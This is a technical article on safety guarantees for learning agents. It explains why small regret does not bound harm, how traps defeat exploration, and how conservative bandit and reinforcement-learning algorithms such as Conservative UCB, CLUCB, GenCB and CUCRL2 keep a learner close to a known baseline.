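# Safety guarantees for learning agents beyond regret: baselines, cost constraints, Lyapunov functions and shields

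## What a regret bound says and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and uses them to improve its later actions. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, and theorists usually grade a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. A proof that regret stays small is a much stronger result about learning than about harm, so researchers have developed other guarantees that bound harm directly.

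### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner faces $K$ actions, called arms. In each of $T$ rounds it picks one arm, observes what that arm pays, and gets no information about what the others would have paid. The original motivation came from clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and the rounds are patients. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the regret after $T$ rounds as

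$$R_T = \max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{I_t,t},$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the reward of arm $i$ in round $t$ and $I_t$ is the arm that the learner picks. The first sum is what the best single arm would have earned in hindsight, and the second is what the learner earned.

In a stochastic bandit each arm pays random rewards, independent from round to round, with a fixed mean $\mu_i$. Write $\mu^*$ for the largest mean, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap of arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner plays it. The pseudo-regret is then

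$$\overline{R}_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

Pseudo-regret ignores luck in the payouts. Suppose two arms each pay 1 on a fair coin flip and 0 otherwise. Neither arm is better, so the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does, but the regret is not. Over 10,000 rounds, the luckier arm pays on average about 28 more than the expected 5,000, and the learner cannot tell in advance which arm that will be. These fluctuations are of order $\sqrt{T}$. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, this is why bounds on expected regret cannot in general beat $\sqrt{T}$, while pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as $\ln T$. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) leave out the expectation and treat $\sum_i \Delta_i N_i(T)$ as a random quantity, which lets them bound the risk of exploration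 in a single run.

### Markov decision processes

In a bandit problem, the learner's actions do not change the arms available later. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, receives a reward, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy assigns an action to each state, and its value in a state is the expected total reward from there on, sometimes with a discount on later rewards.

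Many models divide time into episodes of a fixed number of steps, each beginning in the same state $s_1$. Regret over $m$ episodes is the total shortfall in value, $\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right]$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$ and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. For models with one unbroken run, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as $T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy attains. This definition compares the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path through the states, rather than one that starts from wherever the learner has ended up. The difference matters a good deal when some states have no way out.

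### Confidence intervals, optimism and "with probability at least 1 − δ"

After $s$ plays of an arm with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward $\hat\mu$ estimates the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean is below $\hat\mu + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2s)}$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 0.12 after 100 plays and 0.04 after 1,000. A matching lower limit gives the other end of the confidence interval.

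Optimism means acting on the favourable end of that interval. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) plays, in every round, the arm whose upper limit is highest. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and in the latter case one more play narrows its interval. For rewards between 0 and 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that UCB with a parameter $\alpha > 2$ has pseudo-regret of at most

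$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{2\alpha}{\Delta_i}\ln T + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-2}\right).$$

Auer and colleagues extend the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called UCRL2. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and considers all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given those counts. From these it picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward and computes a near-optimal policy for it. It follows that policy until the count for some state and action has doubled, then computes a new one.

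Optimism can conflict with safety because it makes an action more attractive the less is known about it. Algorithms with safety constraints often keep optimism for choosing what to explore, but use the unfavourable end of the confidence interval to judge whether an action is safe, a practice known as pessimism.

Even a cleverer rule would have to try bad arms. For arms that pay 0 or 1, any strategy that does well on every such bandit must, in the long run, play each worse arm about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ times, where kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the two payout rates apart. If the best treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, the formula gives about 450 patients on the worse treatment out of 10,000. If the other cures only 10%, it gives about 17, and this number still grows with $T$.

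The phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" usually refers to the event that every confidence interval contains its true value in every round. The bound then follows by arithmetic, but if any interval misses, the theorem places no limit on the loss. So $\delta$ is a probability per run, not per round, and with $\delta = 0.01$ the theorem allows about ten of 1,000 separate runs to go arbitrarily badly. This probability also depends on the model's assumptions. If rewards are not independent, for example, or drift over time, $\delta$ may no longer bound the chance of failure.

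A bound on expected regret also does not rule out occasional runs with much higher regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's pseudo-regret usually stays near its logarithmic mean, but the probability that it is of order $T$, meaning the learner has hardly learnt at all, shrinks only polynomially in $T$. Strategies that do not rely on knowing the number of rounds in advance basically cannot make that probability shrink exponentially.

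### Why small regret is not safety

A regret figure does not distinguish between learners that lose the same expected total reward in different ways. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 1 in each of 10,000 rounds. One learner receives 0 in the first 100 rounds and 1 in every round after that. A second receives 0.99 in every round. Both have a regret of 100. If a reward of 0 means that a patient was seriously injured, the first learner injures 100 patients in a row, while the second may injure none. A third learner is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and receives 0 in every round of the remaining run, so its expected regret is also 100.

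One limitation of a regret bound is that the reward may omit the harm. If a trial counts cures and ignores side effects, the "best policy" is the one with the most cures, whatever its side effects, and a learner with zero regret reproduces those too. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward that departs only rarely from the designers' true utility can still lead the agent into very bad states. Learning the reward from data does not remove the problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but it also shows that a reward model with low error on its data can produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation leads the policy into situations that the data covered poorly.

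Even if the reward is right, regret is a sum, so later success dilutes early harm. A learner whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$ can receive zero reward in 100 rounds out of 10,000, and in 1,000 out of a million. Its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which is the result theorists want, but the number of disastrous rounds that the bound permits grows tenfold. Wu and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, so the company could run out of cash before the better strategy paid off.

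### Ergodicity and traps

Most regret proofs also make the more basic assumption that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state is reachable from any other under a suitable policy, so the agent can eventually recover from any error. Regret theorists call this property "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every policy reaches every state. For safety, the weaker property is the important one because it already rules out permanent damage.

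Auer and colleagues make the assumption quantitative. The diameter $D$ of an MDP is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states. With probability $1-\delta$, for every starting state and every $T>1$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$c\,D\,S\sqrt{T A \log(T/\delta)},$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and a constant $c$. The factor $D$ is there because one bad exploratory step can land the learner in a part of the MDP from which it takes about $D$ steps to return. If there is no way back, $D$ is infinite and the bound is empty. Recent theory keeps the assumption: *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) derives a bound that grows with $D^3$. Nor can the learner find out cheaply which kind of environment it is in. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating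 Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that without prior knowledge no efficient learner attains logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite; its example turns on telling a state that takes $1/\varepsilon$ steps to reach from one that is out of reach altogether. It is also worth noticing how little a finite diameter rules out. A failure that takes a year to repair counts as recoverable.

Physical systems often cannot recover from failure on their own. A robot helicopter that crashes, for example, needs outside help. Much reinforcement learning was developed on video games, which are misleading here because the agent can start again after a loss. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with real actions that are irreversibly bad, which the agent must avoid without ever having seen an example.

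A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and where it can no longer get good reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-action example. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment. Before its first move, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it starts with $b$ with probability $q$, its expected regret is at least about $qT$ in the original environment and at least about $(1-q)T$ in the swapped one. These bounds add up to $T$, so any algorithm loses, in expectation, at least about half of the maximum total reward in one of the two environments.

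If a learner keeps exploring by picking at random among four actions in 10% of its steps, and one of the four leads into a trap from some state, each visit to that state carries at least a 2.5% chance of falling in. After 100 visits the chance of having avoided the trap is at most 8%, and after 200 it is below 1%. Exploring less over time does not necessarily prevent this. A bandit learner whose exploration rate falls in proportion to $1/t$ can have logarithmic regret, but the sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so with independent random draws it keeps trying every arm. If one arm were a trap, the learner would fall in with probability 1.

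Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a far more general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. They also assume that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that gives near-maximal reward forever. Suppose such an agent tries some course of action only $n$ times, although the occasion for it keeps recurring. Another computable environment is identical to the true one until try $n+1$, and gives maximal reward forever after that. The agent never makes that try, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one it passes up heaven forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If one of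 the things it tries has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, its chance of surviving $m$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. The agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself.

The premise is demanding, since few designers need an agent that succeeds in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent may instead conclude at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk, and stop, in which case it may never find the better action. Their theorem also depends heavily on the comparison used, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal when it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find the same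 weakness in definitions of regret that take earlier errors as given. They list three solutions, which are to assume that errors are recoverable, to supply prior knowledge, or to let the agent ask for help. The last of these is the basis of the algorithms designed for environments with traps.

### Questions to ask of a safety guarantee

The same few questions separate a guarantee that would have protected the patients from one that would not.

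- Which quantity does the theorem bound? It may be lost reward, a separate cost signal, or the probability of reaching a bad state. Harm that is not in that quantity is outside the guarantee.
- Against what reference? The best policy from the start, the best policy from the learner's present position, a known baseline and a fixed limit are four different standards, and an agent in a trap can meet the one that starts from its present position.
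- Does the limit apply to each step, to each episode, or to the total? Wu and colleagues require their revenue constraint to hold at every round, and point out that earlier algorithms met it only at the end.
- Does it hold in expectation or with high probability? An average over many runs can look healthy while the typical run goes to ruin. A gambler who gains 50% on heads and loses 40% on tails grows richer by 5% a round in expectation, yet one head and one tail together leave only 90% of the stake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) studies reward processes that are non-ergodic in this other sense of the word, where the average over time in one run differs from the average over runs.
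- Does it cover the learning period, or only what comes out of it? *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) distinguishes cumulative regret, which counts every round, from simple regret, which grades only the learner's final recommendation. A low simple regret is compatible with any amount of harm along the way.
- Given what prior knowledge? *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier results on learning safely without outside help assume an agent that starts with a strictly safe policy (one that meets the constraints with room to spare), returns periodically to a starting state, and observes the safety costs. Someone has to obtain that first safe policy, and the theorem does not cover how they do it.

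## Staying close to a known baseline

Most organisations that could use a learning algorithm already have some way of doing the job. A hospital has a standard treatment, and a shop has a website that brings in a steady income. Conservative methods use this practice as a baseline and guarantee that the learner never falls far behind it.

### The conservative constraint and its budget

Wu and colleagues add a default arm, arm 0, to an ordinary bandit with $K$ other arms. Arm 0 is the baseline. The learner may experiment with the others, but at every moment its total reward must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what arm 0 would have earned. When rewards are random, they apply the constraint to the mean rewards of the arms that the learner chose:

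$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for all } t.$$

The constraint depends only on the mean rewards of the chosen actions, so luck in the observed rewards can neither cause nor prevent a violation. The budget is the left side minus the right, $Z_t = \sum_{s\le t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$, and the constraint holds as long as the budget never falls below zero.

Suppose the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Each play raises the requirement by 0.45, so playing the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget on average. An arm with a mean of 0.4 reduces the budget by 0.05, and an arm that gives no reward reduces it by 0.45. An arm with a mean of 0.46 still adds 0.01, even though it is worse than the baseline.

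The learner starts with a budget of zero, and before it first tries an unknown arm it must allow for the arm giving no reward. After $m$ baseline plays, a trial with no reward would leave a budget of $0.05m - 0.45$. The learner therefore needs nine baseline plays and can first try an unknown arm in round 10. In general it needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ baseline plays, whatever the baseline's reward, which is 99 plays when $\alpha = 0.01$.

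### BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB

The obvious way to meet the constraint is to build up a budget by playing the baseline before exploring. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. Over $n$ rounds, a version of UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{Kn\log(\log(n)/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. BudgetFirst plays the baseline until the budget would cover a loss of that size, then runs UCB without further checks.

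BudgetFirst can take too long to save up its budget. With four unknown arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, the regret bound is about 676 even if its hidden constant is only 1. Each baseline play saves 0.05, so BudgetFirst needs about 13,500 rounds to save that much, which is longer than the whole experiment.

Conservative UCB instead experiments whenever the budget allows and returns to the baseline when the budget runs low. In each round $t$, it takes the following steps.

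1. For the baseline, whose mean the learner is assumed to know, set both ends of the confidence interval to $\mu_0$.
2. For every other arm, take the average reward so far, plus or minus $\sqrt{\psi(s)/s}$, where $s$ is the number of times the learner has played it. A simple choice is $\psi(s) = 2\log(Ks^3/\delta)$. If the lower limit comes out negative, set it to zero, since no arm has a negative mean.
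3. Find the arm $J$ with the highest upper limit. This is the arm that UCB would play.
4. Estimate what the budget would be after playing $J$, using lower limits throughout: add up the current lower limit of the chosen arm for every past round, add the lower limit of $J$, and subtract $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.
5. If the result is zero or more, play $J$. Otherwise play the baseline.

The learner chooses $J$ optimistically but tests the budget pessimistically. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every confidence interval contains its true mean. The estimate in step 4 then never exceeds the true budget, so the constraint holds in every round. Step 4 also re-estimates the rewards from past rounds, so an arm that the learner first counted as giving no reward counts for more once the data show that its mean reward is positive.

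This credit can take a long time to arrive. The analysis allows for noise as large as a standard normal variable's, so the intervals start out very wide. With four unknown arms and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, an arm whose average reward is 0.6 keeps a lower limit of zero for about its first 140 plays. During that time, each trial still requires nine baseline plays, even though the arm is better than the baseline and every trial actually adds to the budget.

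### What the constraint costs

With $L = \psi(n)$, which grows only logarithmically, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB meets the constraint and has a regret of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

both with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ordinary UCB already incurs the first term, so the second is the price of the constraint. Under BudgetFirst the price is a factor instead. It multiplies the $\sqrt{n}$ term by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example.

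The proof starts from the last round in which the learner played the baseline. The pessimistic budget was negative in that round, so the total that baseline plays had added to the budget, $\alpha\mu_0$ each, was less than the most that the experiments could have taken from it. UCB plays an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ at most about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ times, which limits how much the experiments could have taken and therefore the number of baseline plays.

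A more detailed version of the theorem gives the penalty as a sum over the $K$ other arms, plus a smaller term that does not grow with $n$. Arm $i$ contributes $\frac{6L}{\alpha\mu_0} \cdot \frac{\Delta_0}{\max\{\Delta_i,\, \Delta_0-\Delta_i\}}$, where $\Delta_0$ is the baseline's gap.

So the constraint adds little regret when the baseline is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards the bad arms and loses little reward while it plays the baseline. If the learner doesn't know $\mu_0$, it can estimate it with a confidence interval, as it does for the other arms, and the factor 6 becomes 7.

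No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If $\mu_0$ is not too close to 0 or 1, any learner that meets the constraint in expectation has, on some bandit, an expected regret of at least about $K/(51\,\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$, whichever is larger. This matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor and the constants. The proof uses only the constraint at the final round, so allowing the learner to fall behind temporarily would not improve the order of its worst-case regret.

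The constraint adds more regret when an adversary can choose the rewards. The baseline's reward is fixed and known, and the learner runs a standard adversarial algorithm whenever its total reward would still satisfy the constraint if the next reward were zero. This strategy adds regret of order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20 and its square is 400. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the larger added regret comes from the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself.

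In their simulation, the baseline has a mean of 0.5 and the four other arms have means of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They average the results over about 4,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. Conservative UCB has higher regret as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it does nearly as well as UCB over longer horizons. Not knowing the baseline's mean makes fairly little difference. They also test Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that aims to meet the constraint only at the end. It has much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it can explore early, but it breaks the constraint in the early rounds. Allowing the algorithm to fall behind the baseline temporarily therefore reduces regret a good deal in practice, even though it does not improve the worst case.

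The simulation is needed because the theorem is not informative at this scale. For these means, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the detailed penalty term is about 23,000 with the simple choice of $\psi$ and more than 5,000 with a tighter one that Wu and colleagues recommend, while the worst possible regret is 2,000. The theorem correctly describes how the added regret grows, but it does not predict its size in a trial with 10,000 patients.

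### Linear bandits and actual rewards

With separate arms, playing one arm gives no information about the others. In a linear bandit, each action has a list of numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, $\langle\theta^*,\phi_a\rangle$, with the same unknown weights $\theta^*$ for all actions, so what the learner finds out about one advertisement or drug also helps it predict the rewards of similar ones. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) adapts the constraint to this setting and allows the available actions and the baseline's choice to change from round to round, for example because each round brings a different customer.

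Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a confidence set of plausible weights. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and plays it only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable ones. The test uses one worst-case weight vector for the whole history, which makes it less severe than taking a separate worst case for each past action. They prove that, for a fixed $\delta$, CLUCB plays the baseline only a limited number of times however long it runs, so the penalty does not grow with the horizon. If the designer lowers $\delta$ for longer runs, as is common, the penalty grows logarithmically.

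In a simulation with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds. The ordinary linear algorithm broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially for small $\alpha$.

These guarantees concern expected rewards and hold with high probability, but a start-up with debts to repay may need a guarantee about the money it actually receives. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, provide one with GenCB, a wrapper for any standard bandit algorithm. GenCB allows an experiment only if the reward received so far would still meet the constraint even if the experiment earned nothing, so the constraint holds with certainty. Wu and colleagues use the same test against an adversary. For random rewards, the constraint adds a constant to the regret that does not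 depend on the horizon or on $\delta$.

GenCB can also be less cautious than Conservative UCB. In the running example, both make their first trial in round 10. If the trial gives a reward of 1, the learner's total is 5.5 and the requirement is 4.5, so GenCB can make two more trials even if both give nothing. Under Conservative UCB, the same success makes no immediate difference because the arm's lower limit is still zero.

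The certainty requires strong assumptions. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline must give a known constant reward, or at least a reward within a known range that excludes zero. Du and colleagues use a bank deposit as their example. The assumption about the baseline fails for a medical treatment that cures some patients and not others. Counting actual rewards also means that lucky results with a bad arm allow further trials of it.

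### A limit on every round

All the constraints so far apply to running totals, so one patient's good result can offset another's bad one. A stage-wise constraint instead requires the chosen action's expected reward in each round to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline action's. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies this version, which Khezeli and Bitar introduced in 2019.

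A stage-wise constraint leaves the learner no budget for exploration, which makes learning impossible when the arms are separate. An unknown arm might give zero reward, and playing the baseline gives no information about it, so the learner is never allowed to try it. In linear bandits, the learner can still explore if it can blend actions. Moradipari and colleagues assume that any mixture of two actions is itself an available action, so the learner can play mostly the baseline with a small share $\rho$ of a random action. If the baseline's reward is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the random action's reward could be as low as $-1$, the share can be at most one thirtieth. The learner can gradually estimate the weights even from such small variations.

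Their algorithm estimates a safe set of actions that meet the constraint under every plausible set of weights. It plays the blended baseline until the data cover all directions of the feature space well enough, then chooses from the safe set. They prove that the number of baseline plays grows only as $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in the earlier work, and that regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

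This constraint applies only to the expected reward of each patient's treatment, so Moradipari and colleagues go too far when they say that a clinical trial under it "does not cause harm to any single patient's health". A treatment with an expected cure rate of 45% still leaves more than half of the patients who receive it uncured. The constraint does stop researchers from knowingly giving one patient a much worse prospect because earlier patients did well. It also relies on blending, which may work for drug doses but hardly for a choice between surgery and no surgery.

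Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply the stage-wise constraint to many related tasks at once, and every task must meet it in every round. The tasks share a small number of underlying features, so data from one help with the others. Their algorithm also begins with a blend of baseline and random actions. In experiments on synthetic data and film ratings, it met the constraints throughout. The analysis assumes that the features of the chosen actions are independent and normally distributed. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive once the learner starts choosing actions based on what it has learnt.

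It also matters whose reward the constraint applies to. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents agrees on one action per round, and each agent has its own reward weights. The constraint applies to the agents' average reward, so the chosen actions can satisfy it in every round while one agent consistently does far worse than under the baseline.

### Four ways to state the constraint in a Markov decision process

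In an MDP, unlike in a bandit, the baseline's reward depends on the state that the learner's earlier actions have led to. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider four ways of extending the constraint to an agent that runs without restarts, and reject three of them.

A simple option is to replace the reward of each arm with the gain $g^\pi$ of each policy, its long-run average reward per step, and to require

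$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\pi_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,g^{\pi_b},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy in use at step $i$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. The gain, however, describes what a policy earns eventually. Imagine a policy that earns nothing for 500 steps and 1 per step from then on. Its gain is 1. If the agent follows it for 100 steps and then switches to another policy, this condition credits it with 100, although it has earned nothing.

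A condition that compares the rewards the agent actually receives with those the baseline would have received avoids this problem, but no algorithm can meet it at every step, because even the optimal policy will sometimes have bad luck when the baseline would have had good luck. Allowing for chance would require slack of order $\sqrt{t}$, which makes the condition looser over time. Du and colleagues can guarantee actual rewards in a bandit only because their baseline gives a known reward and the learner can return to it at any time and receive the same reward.

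Taking expectations on both sides removes the effect of luck. The agent's expected total reward, averaged over everything that could happen when the algorithm runs, must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Garcelon and colleagues find this requirement reasonable, but the agent has no practical way to check it because it sees only one run. It could build a model of the environment and estimate the average by simulating its own learning process many times, but this would take too much computation, and the error in the estimate would grow with $t$.

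The condition they adopt takes the sequence of policies that the agent has actually chosen, $\mu_t = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$, as fixed, and averages only over the rewards and transitions that those policies could have produced from the starting state $s_1$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1, \mu_t\Big] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1, \pi_b\Big].$$

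The agent can estimate both sides of the condition from its data, so an algorithm can satisfy it with high probability. But the average is over paths from the starting state, including those the agent did not take. If a policy usually has a good outcome but had a bad one this time, the agent still gets credit for the usual outcome.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the environment restarts after a fixed number of steps. The expected reward of each episode then replaces an arm's mean, and the condition has the same form as the one for bandits.

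### The CUCRL2 algorithm

CUCRL2 adds a safety test to UCRL2. It works in episodes of varying length, and at the start of each it computes UCRL2's optimistic policy. It then evaluates that policy under the least favourable plausible MDP to check whether following it for the episode would still satisfy the conservative condition. If so, the agent follows the optimistic policy until the episode ends; otherwise it follows the baseline.

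For this test the algorithm has to estimate what a policy earns in a limited time, including the time it takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. A policy with gain $g$ earns, in $T$ steps, an expected total between $Tg - \mathrm{sp}(h)$ and $Tg + \mathrm{sp}(h)$. Here $h$ is the policy's bias, which measures how much better or worse than average it does because of the state it starts in, and $\mathrm{sp}(h)$ is the difference between the best and the worst starting state. Apart from small error terms, the test at the start of episode $k$ is

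$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(T_j\,g_j^- - \mathrm{sp}(h_j^-)\right) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(t\,g^{\pi_b} + \mathrm{sp}(h^{\pi_b})\right),$$

where $T_j$ is the length of episode $j$, $t$ is the total length of all $k$ episodes, and the minus signs mark pessimistic estimates. The agent does not know in advance how long the new episode will last. CUCRL2 therefore never lets an episode run more than one step longer than the one before it, and the test uses this maximum if the new policy might use up budget.

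The test subtracts a span from the budget for every episode, even when the agent keeps following the baseline, so the budget grows more slowly. In an inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues run, the baseline earns 0.565 per step and has a span of 0.651. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the budget, so in the worst case an episode of baseline play has to last at least 12 steps to increase the budget.

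This charge reflects a real danger. Suppose a shop experiments with very low stocks, and half of its customers go elsewhere. When it returns to its old ordering policy, the baseline, it earns half of what it used to. The constraint still requires 90% of what the baseline would have earned with all the customers, so the budget keeps shrinking even while the shop follows the baseline. The budget recovers only if the customers come back.

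CUCRL2's guarantee assumes that the MDP is ergodic in the strict sense, where every policy eventually reaches every state. Its bound on the time spent on the baseline contains a worst-case diameter, which is the expected travel time between the worst pair of states under the slowest policy. UCRL2 needs only the ordinary diameter, which uses the fastest policy. The slowest policy matters for CUCRL2 because the agent must put a lower limit on what its past policies earned, and some of them may have been slow to leave bad states. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this dependence on the worst-case diameter is unavoidable. The ergodicity assumption also excludes traps, where a bad experiment does the most damage.

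Under these assumptions, CUCRL2 meets the condition at every step with high probability, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as UCRL2's. It may follow the baseline for on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps, whereas Conservative UCB does so for only a logarithmic number. With restarts, the number of baseline episodes is also logarithmic.

In the inventory experiment, which averages 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the baseline earns about 94% of the optimum. CUCRL2 never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 broke it in a significant share of them when $\alpha$ was small. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluates all past policies at every episode to estimate the budget better. According to the paper, this improves performance but invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

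### What the constraint permits

A learner can meet a conservative constraint and still do a great deal of harm. In the running example, the budget is 50 after 1,000 baseline rounds. Each round with no reward uses up 0.45, so the learner may have about 111 such rounds in a row. After 100,000 baseline rounds, it may have about 11,000. If a reward of zero means that a patient died, the constraint permits more deaths the longer the hospital has treated patients well, which is strange for a safety guarantee.

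Conservative UCB would not normally accumulate such a large budget, because it starts using the budget as soon as it has enough for one trial. This spreads out its early experiments. BudgetFirst builds up a budget first and then lets UCB use it without checks, which makes long runs of bad rounds a real possibility. A designer could also create a large budget by counting years of past baseline performance. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) rules this out by letting past data improve the estimates but not add to the budget. It requires the designer to state any extra allowance as a separate reserve.

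The allowance grows in this way because the constraint is a percentage. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead requires that the expected total loss relative to the baseline grow only logarithmically. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, such an allowance doubles, whereas a percentage allowance grows a thousandfold. The algorithm uses a randomised baseline that covers every arm, so playing the baseline also provides information about the alternatives.

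How much loss a percentage allows also depends on what a reward of zero stands for. With a baseline of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner must average at least 0.45. If the designers add 1 to every reward, the baseline becomes 1.5 and the requirement 1.35, which corresponds to 0.35 on the old scale. The change leaves regret and the best policy unaffected but triples the allowed shortfall from the baseline, from 0.05 to 0.15.

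The guarantee is also weak if the baseline is bad, because it only limits how much worse than the baseline the learner can do, as measured by the reward. If the standard treatment injures one patient in 20, a learner that always gives that treatment injures just as many and easily satisfies the constraint. A worse baseline also sets a lower standard. If the old treatment cures 10% of patients, the learner only has to cure 9%, even if a much better treatment is already in use elsewhere.

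Some versions of the constraint count only part of what the learner does. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner shows two items at a time and observes which one the user prefers. The constraint counts only the better of the two, so it does not limit how bad the other may be.

### The complaint that these methods are too cautious

The usual criticism is the opposite, that conservative methods are too conservative. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, grant that these methods have strong guarantees but say that they perform poorly in practice because of their caution, and point to the need to build a budget by playing the baseline. They give no experiments to support this, but Pirotta co-invented CUCRL2, so the criticism comes from someone who has worked on such methods. The running example also supports it, since a learner that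 plays the baseline nine times for every trial of a better arm wastes most of its time.

Later work has mostly tried to remove the excess caution. Du and colleagues attribute it to the use of lower confidence limits in the budget test, and GenCB uses actual rewards instead. In their experiments, with up to 144 arms and 50 runs per algorithm, GenCB played the baseline less often than earlier conservative methods and had significantly lower regret. In one test in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, the conservative learner met its constraint throughout, while the unconstrained learner violated it for roughly the first 190 rounds. The conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and always choosing the baseline gave 2.47 times the regret of the conservative learner.

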